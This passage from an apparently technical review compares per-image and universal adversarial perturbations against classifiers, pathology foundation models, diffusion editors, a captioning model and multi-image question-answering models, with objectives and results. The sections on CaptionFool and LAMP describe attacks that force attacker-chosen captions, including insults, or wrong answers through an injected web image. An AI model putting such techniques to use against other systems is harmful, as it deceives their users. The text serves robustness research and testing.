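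$$r \propto W^{\mathsf T}(w_k - w_j) .$$

Perturbations found by PGD had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. When the model had as many hidden values as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Any change big enough to alter the model's answer also changed the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues also used the model to study transfer. When the training inputs were uncorrelated, models with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With correlations between pairs of classes, 33% transferred. Correlations across all classes forced the models into almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

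In image classifiers, the effect depended on how much the researchers compressed the representation. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer before the class scores. When this layer had two units for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. The two-unit version also classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3%.

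Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that regularisation may therefore create weaknesses. The correlation measures which classes an attack affects, not how large a perturbation it needs, so this result is compatible with the work of Tanay, Griffin and Galloway, in which weight decay made linear classifiers harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

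Gorton and Lewis go further, writing that superposition could explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. They list six, including transfer across models and the drawbacks of adversarial training, but not universal perturbations. Both papers attack inputs one at a time, so their evidence concerns per-image perturbations.

The formula for r depends on the two classes but not on the input, so every input of class j has the same best perturbation towards class k. This is because the model is linear, and it holds with or without superposition. In a deep network, the class directions in the last layer are also the same for every image, but the effect of a pixel on that layer varies from image to image. Superposition could explain universal perturbations if the same small change to the pixels activated the same interfering features in most images. Researchers could test this by computing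 v for networks with layers of different widths and checking whether the overlaps between class directions predict v's dominant labels.

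## Since 2021: both kinds of perturbation on large pretrained models

Nearly all the results so far come from networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Many image systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, mostly without labels, that others reuse for many tasks. The model turns an image into a list of numbers called features. To build a classifier, a user can leave the model unchanged and train a small linear classifier on the features. Other systems pass the features to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question.

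### Attacking the features

An attacker who doesn't know what task the model will be used for can still attack its features. Write F(x) for the features of image x. A per-image attack on them solves

$$\min_r \; \cos\big(F(x+r),\,F(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

and a universal attack solves

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(F(x+v),\,F(x)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

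Neither formula contains a label or a decision boundary. The cosine similarity is at its maximum at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for an FGSM step from the unaltered image. The attacker therefore has to start from a random perturbation, as PGD does.

Changing the features doesn't guarantee a mistake, because a classifier may ignore the ones that changed. But the same perturbation can harm every system that uses the model, including those the attacker doesn't know about.

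With equal budgets and objectives, the best universal perturbation still can't do better on average than the best per-image perturbations. Experiments can only measure the size of this gap, and they need equal budgets and objectives to do so.

### One tile, one tissue type, or every tile

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison. Pathology software usually cuts the scan of a tissue slide into small square images. The paper calls these patches, but they are called tiles here because vision transformers divide each one again into patches. Wang and colleagues used tiles of 224 by 224 pixels from colorectal tissue, in nine classes such as fat, mucus and tumour. They made the comparison on UNI2-h, one of seven pathology foundation models in the study. A linear classifier on UNI2-h's features labelled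 97.37% of the tiles correctly.

Wang and colleagues computed perturbations at three levels of generality. An attacker who has a digital copy of a patient's tile can make a perturbation for that tile alone. An attacker who knows only the tissue type can make one perturbation for all tiles of that type, and an attacker who has neither the tile nor its tissue type needs a universal perturbation. For the first two levels, the researchers raised the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the correct label. For the universal perturbation, they lowered the average cosine similarity between the original and altered features, without using the classifier.

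The universal perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 20 grey levels, twice the ℓ∞ budget of the 2016 paper. Computing it took 1,800 small updates on 900 tiles and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each attack.

| Perturbation made for | Accuracy on tiles used to compute it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| One tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
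| One tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| All tiles | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The contrast found on ImageNet classifiers is clear here too. A perturbation made for one tile always works on that tile and almost never on another. Compared with these, a single perturbation made for all tiles succeeds 14 percentage points less often on tiles the attacker already has, but 83 points more often on new ones.

The 14-point gap does not isolate the effect of generality, however, because the attacks also have different objectives. With nine equally common classes, a classifier whose features carry no information is still right about 11% of the time by chance. An attack that only scrambles the features will therefore tend to leave accuracy near 11%, while an attack that raises the loss for the correct label can push every tile towards a wrong one and reduce accuracy to 0%. This difference could account for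 some or most of the gap. The budgets may also differ, since the main text states one only for the universal perturbation.

On new tiles, the universal perturbation did more damage than the class-specific ones. An attacker who knows the class could also use the universal perturbation, so the class-specific attack must have missed better perturbations. Under that attack, the model's accuracy was 1.42% on the tiles used to compute the perturbations and 29.80% on new ones, which suggests that the attack overfitted. The universal attack did not overfit, and using all 100,000 training tiles instead of 900 made it no stronger.

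Random noise of the same size barely affected any of the seven models. Wang and colleagues call the universal perturbation visually imperceptible, but their evidence is example images, as in the 2016 paper, rather than a test on pathologists.

### New datasets and new models

The attack was weaker when the images or the model changed. When Wang and colleagues added the same perturbation to tiles from a different collection, covering six types of tumour, accuracy fell by only about 20% across the models. So the near-total failure on new colorectal tiles depends partly on their resemblance to the 900 tiles used in the attack.

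On colorectal tiles, the perturbation computed for UNI2-h also reduced the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and that of Prov-Gigapath from 96.42% to 48.69%. These figures measure transfer across both images and models, because the perturbation was computed without using these tiles or either model.

Wang and colleagues improved transfer across models by weakening the attack on the source model, UNI2-h. While computing v, they randomly hid parts of the input and dropped some of the attention signals that carry information between a vision transformer's patches. Without these restrictions, v did more harm to UNI2-h and less to the other models. Larger updates to v always strengthened the attack on UNI2-h, but an intermediate size did the most damage to the other models. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same trade-off between strength on the source model and transfer with per-image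 attacks on ImageNet.

Another way to improve transfer is to compute v on several models. Wang and colleagues switched to a randomly chosen model from a pool every eight updates. With a larger pool, v damaged models outside the pool more broadly and evenly, but damaged each model inside it less. This loss is separate from the one that comes from making v work on many images.

All seven models are vision transformers, and Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarities in how the models learned to represent tissue. They did not test other model designs, and they tested only the labels of single tiles, whereas a diagnosis usually combines many tiles from a slide. They expect those diagnoses to fail too, but provide no evidence for this.

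### Protecting photographs from editing

In image editing, the perturbation is a defense that the owner of a photograph adds to stop someone else's model from altering the picture without permission. Most editing models are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps, guided by a text such as "a cat on the sand". Layers called cross-attention add information from the words to each part of the picture.

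Earlier protection methods compute a perturbation for each photograph. One of them, the encoder attack, moves the model's internal representation of the photograph towards that of a plain black image. If E is the part of the model that produces this representation, the method solves

$$\min_r \; \|E(x+r) - E(x_{\text{black}})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, computed one perturbation for all photographs, with a different objective. They chose a target picture x\*, such as a tiger, and its description t\*. Write C_ℓ(x, t) for the output of cross-attention layer ℓ when the model receives image x and text t. Their universal perturbation solves

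$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\sum_\ell \|C_\ell(x+v,t^*) - C_\ell(x^*,t^*)\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_\ell \|C_\ell(x+v,t) - C_\ell(x,t)\|_2^2\Big]$$

within the budget. The first sum makes the photograph look like a tiger to the model, and the second moves it away from what it really shows. An editor who asks for a cow on mud then gets a picture that has little to do with the cow in the photograph.

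Lee and colleagues used the editing model Stable Diffusion 1.5 to test the perturbation on 500 generated pictures, and compared it with three per-image methods. Budgets in the table are in units of 1/255. The third column compares the edit of a protected picture with the edit of the same picture unprotected, and the fourth compares the edit with the original picture. In both columns, lower values mean better protection. Without protection, the fourth column would be 0.744. In the last column, lower values mean a less visible perturbation.

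| Method | Budget | Similarity to unprotected edit | Similarity to original | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack, per image | 16 | 0.637 | 0.677 | 0.311 |
| Diffusion attack, per image | 16 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.243 |
| Semantic attack, per image | 16 | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.164 |
| Universal | 8 | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.157 |
| Universal | 10 | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.181 |
| Universal | 16 | 0.612 | 0.658 | 0.246 |

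At a budget of 16, the same as for all three per-image methods, the universal perturbation gave the best protection on both measures. At 10, one of the per-image methods was slightly ahead on each of these, but the universal perturbation led on four others that Lee and colleagues report. In a small study, 20 people judged that it disrupted edits much more thoroughly than the per-image methods did. They also found the universal perturbation easier to notice than the semantic attack, even at a budget of 10.

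These results do not necessarily contradict the rule that a shared perturbation is weaker, because the methods compared had different objectives. Lee and colleagues did not run their own objective on one photograph at a time. They also gave the universal perturbation a longer search. The per-image methods took 100 steps for each picture, whereas the universal search went through 10,000 training pictures 20 times and, according to the published algorithm, updated the perturbation after every one, for a total of 200,000 updates. The results show that a good objective with a long search can outweigh the handicap of having to work on every image, but they do not measure the size of that handicap.

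Some of Lee and colleagues' other results come closer to measuring how much protection is lost by making a perturbation universal. They also computed universal perturbations with two of the older objectives, at a budget of 10. With the encoder objective, protection lowered the similarity to the original from 0.744 to 0.708, about half the reduction that the per-image version achieved at a budget of 16. The semantic attack's objective, which disturbs the model's attention to the words in the text, gave 0.704 for the universal version and 0.705 for the per-image one, despite the universal version's smaller budget. On another measure, the per-image version was slightly better. Universality therefore weakened protection considerably for one objective and hardly at all for the other, though the unequal budgets exaggerate the loss for the encoder objective.

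A shared perturbation also can't adapt to the photograph, and it sometimes failed when the object in the picture had a shape similar to the target's. Lee and colleagues suggest switching to another target when this happens, but then somebody has to look at the photograph first, which gives up part of the advantage of a universal method. That advantage is considerable, because the per-image methods needed 8 to 212 seconds per picture on a graphics card, while adding v takes almost no time and could be done on a phone.

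Neither kind of protection holds up well against an editor who tries to remove it. Lee and colleagues cleaned the protected pictures by adding noise and then enlarging them with another diffusion model. This removed most of the protection, raising the similarity to the original to 0.723 for the universal perturbation and 0.723–0.729 for the per-image ones. Anyone who discovers a universal perturbation v can also subtract it from every picture that carries it. Lee and colleagues reply that they can generate many different perturbations, even for the same target.

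### Captions

A captioning model gives an attacker more to choose from, because its output is a sentence. In Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, the attacker picks a sentence such as "a picture of a balloon" and searches for one pattern that makes BLIP, a captioning model, assign it a high probability for any image. The objective is the loss that BLIP's developers used in training, with the chosen sentence in place of the correct caption:

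$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(\text{chosen sentence} \mid x+v)\big] .$$

Parekh computed the patterns on 20 photographs and tested them on 50 from another collection. When a pattern covered seven of the image's patches, about 1.2% of its area, 94% to 96% of the attacks succeeded on average, including those aimed at insults. With three patches, the average success rate for harmless words was 52%. The captions shown in the paper contain the chosen word but not the exact sentence, as in "a balloon with a heart on it", so the attacker controls a word more reliably than a whole caption.

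These patterns are universal but not small by the 2016 definition. The attack builds on Patch-Fool, which limits how many patches change but not how much each pixel changes, so a viewer can see the altered squares. A version that spread the changes over the image had to alter 20% to 35% of the pixels. Parekh tested only BLIP, with full access to its weights, and did not compare the patterns with patterns made for single images.

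### Questions about several images

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed universal perturbations for attacks on models that receive several images at once. When a chatbot reads a web page, for example, it may receive several pictures, and an attacker who places an advertisement there controls only one or two of them. The attacker doesn't know what the other pictures will be, their order, or what the user will ask.

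The perturbations were computed on Mantis-CLIP, a model that answers questions about groups of images. Its image encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The perturbation budget was 12 out of 255. The objective is the sum of five terms. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two push the model's internal values and its attention pattern away from those for clean images. A fourth increases the attention from the unaltered images and the text to the altered images, so that the disturbance spreads. The last weakens the link between an image and its number in the text, such as "image 2", so that the attack works in any position.

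Ishmam and colleagues used two perturbations, since a second one helped a good deal and further ones did not. They tested them on Mantis-CLIP and six other models, with five sets of questions. On average, the models answered 75.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 56.3% under the strongest earlier attacks. One of those was X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP encoders that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Mantis-CLIP answered 22% to 62% of the questions wrong under X-Transfer, depending on the set, and 53% to 84% wrong under the new perturbations.

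These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of transfer across both images and models. The perturbations had the same success rate, 71.9%, on a model with a different encoder, SigLIP, as on Mantis-CLIP itself, and a higher one on the other five models. Attacks do not normally work better on models they were not made for. This probably happened because the success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without the attack, so weaker models appear easier to attack. One of the five sets, NLVR2, also has only two possible answers, so random guessing would produce about the 53% measured on Mantis-CLIP.

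The evidence that the disturbance spreads between images is also mixed. On one set of 217 questions, the success rate was 73.4% with the spreading term. Without it, the rate was 70.3% according to the main text and 61.1% according to the appendix. The smaller difference is about seven questions.

### Choosing an attack for testing

Wang and colleagues propose their universal perturbation as a benchmark for the robustness of medical models, and recommend such tests before hospitals use the models. But the benchmark is too lenient to measure the worst case. UNI2-h kept an accuracy of 12% to 14% under the universal perturbation, while perturbations made for single tiles reduced it to zero. The benchmark would overestimate the robustness of Prov-Gigapath even more, since that model still labelled almost half of the tiles correctly when the perturbation came from another model. A worst-case test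 should attack each image separately, with full access to the model's weights, as the tests behind the RobustBench leaderboard do.

Wang and colleagues also suggest making models resistant by training them on universal perturbations. Training on a fixed collection of these perturbations gave little protection in 2016, and shared adversarial training later worked better on ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues did not try either method on the pathology models.

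A universal perturbation is the better test when the attacker has to act before seeing the image, like the advertiser whose picture will appear beside unknown others. The pathology case fits this description less well, because an attacker who can change the file of a scanned slide can usually read it too. Such an attacker is more likely to lack the weights of the hospital's model than a copy of the tile, so transfer across models matters more. Wang and colleagues measured transfer only for the universal perturbation. Perturbations made for one tile on UNI2-h might fool Virchow2 on the same tile more or less often than the universal one did.
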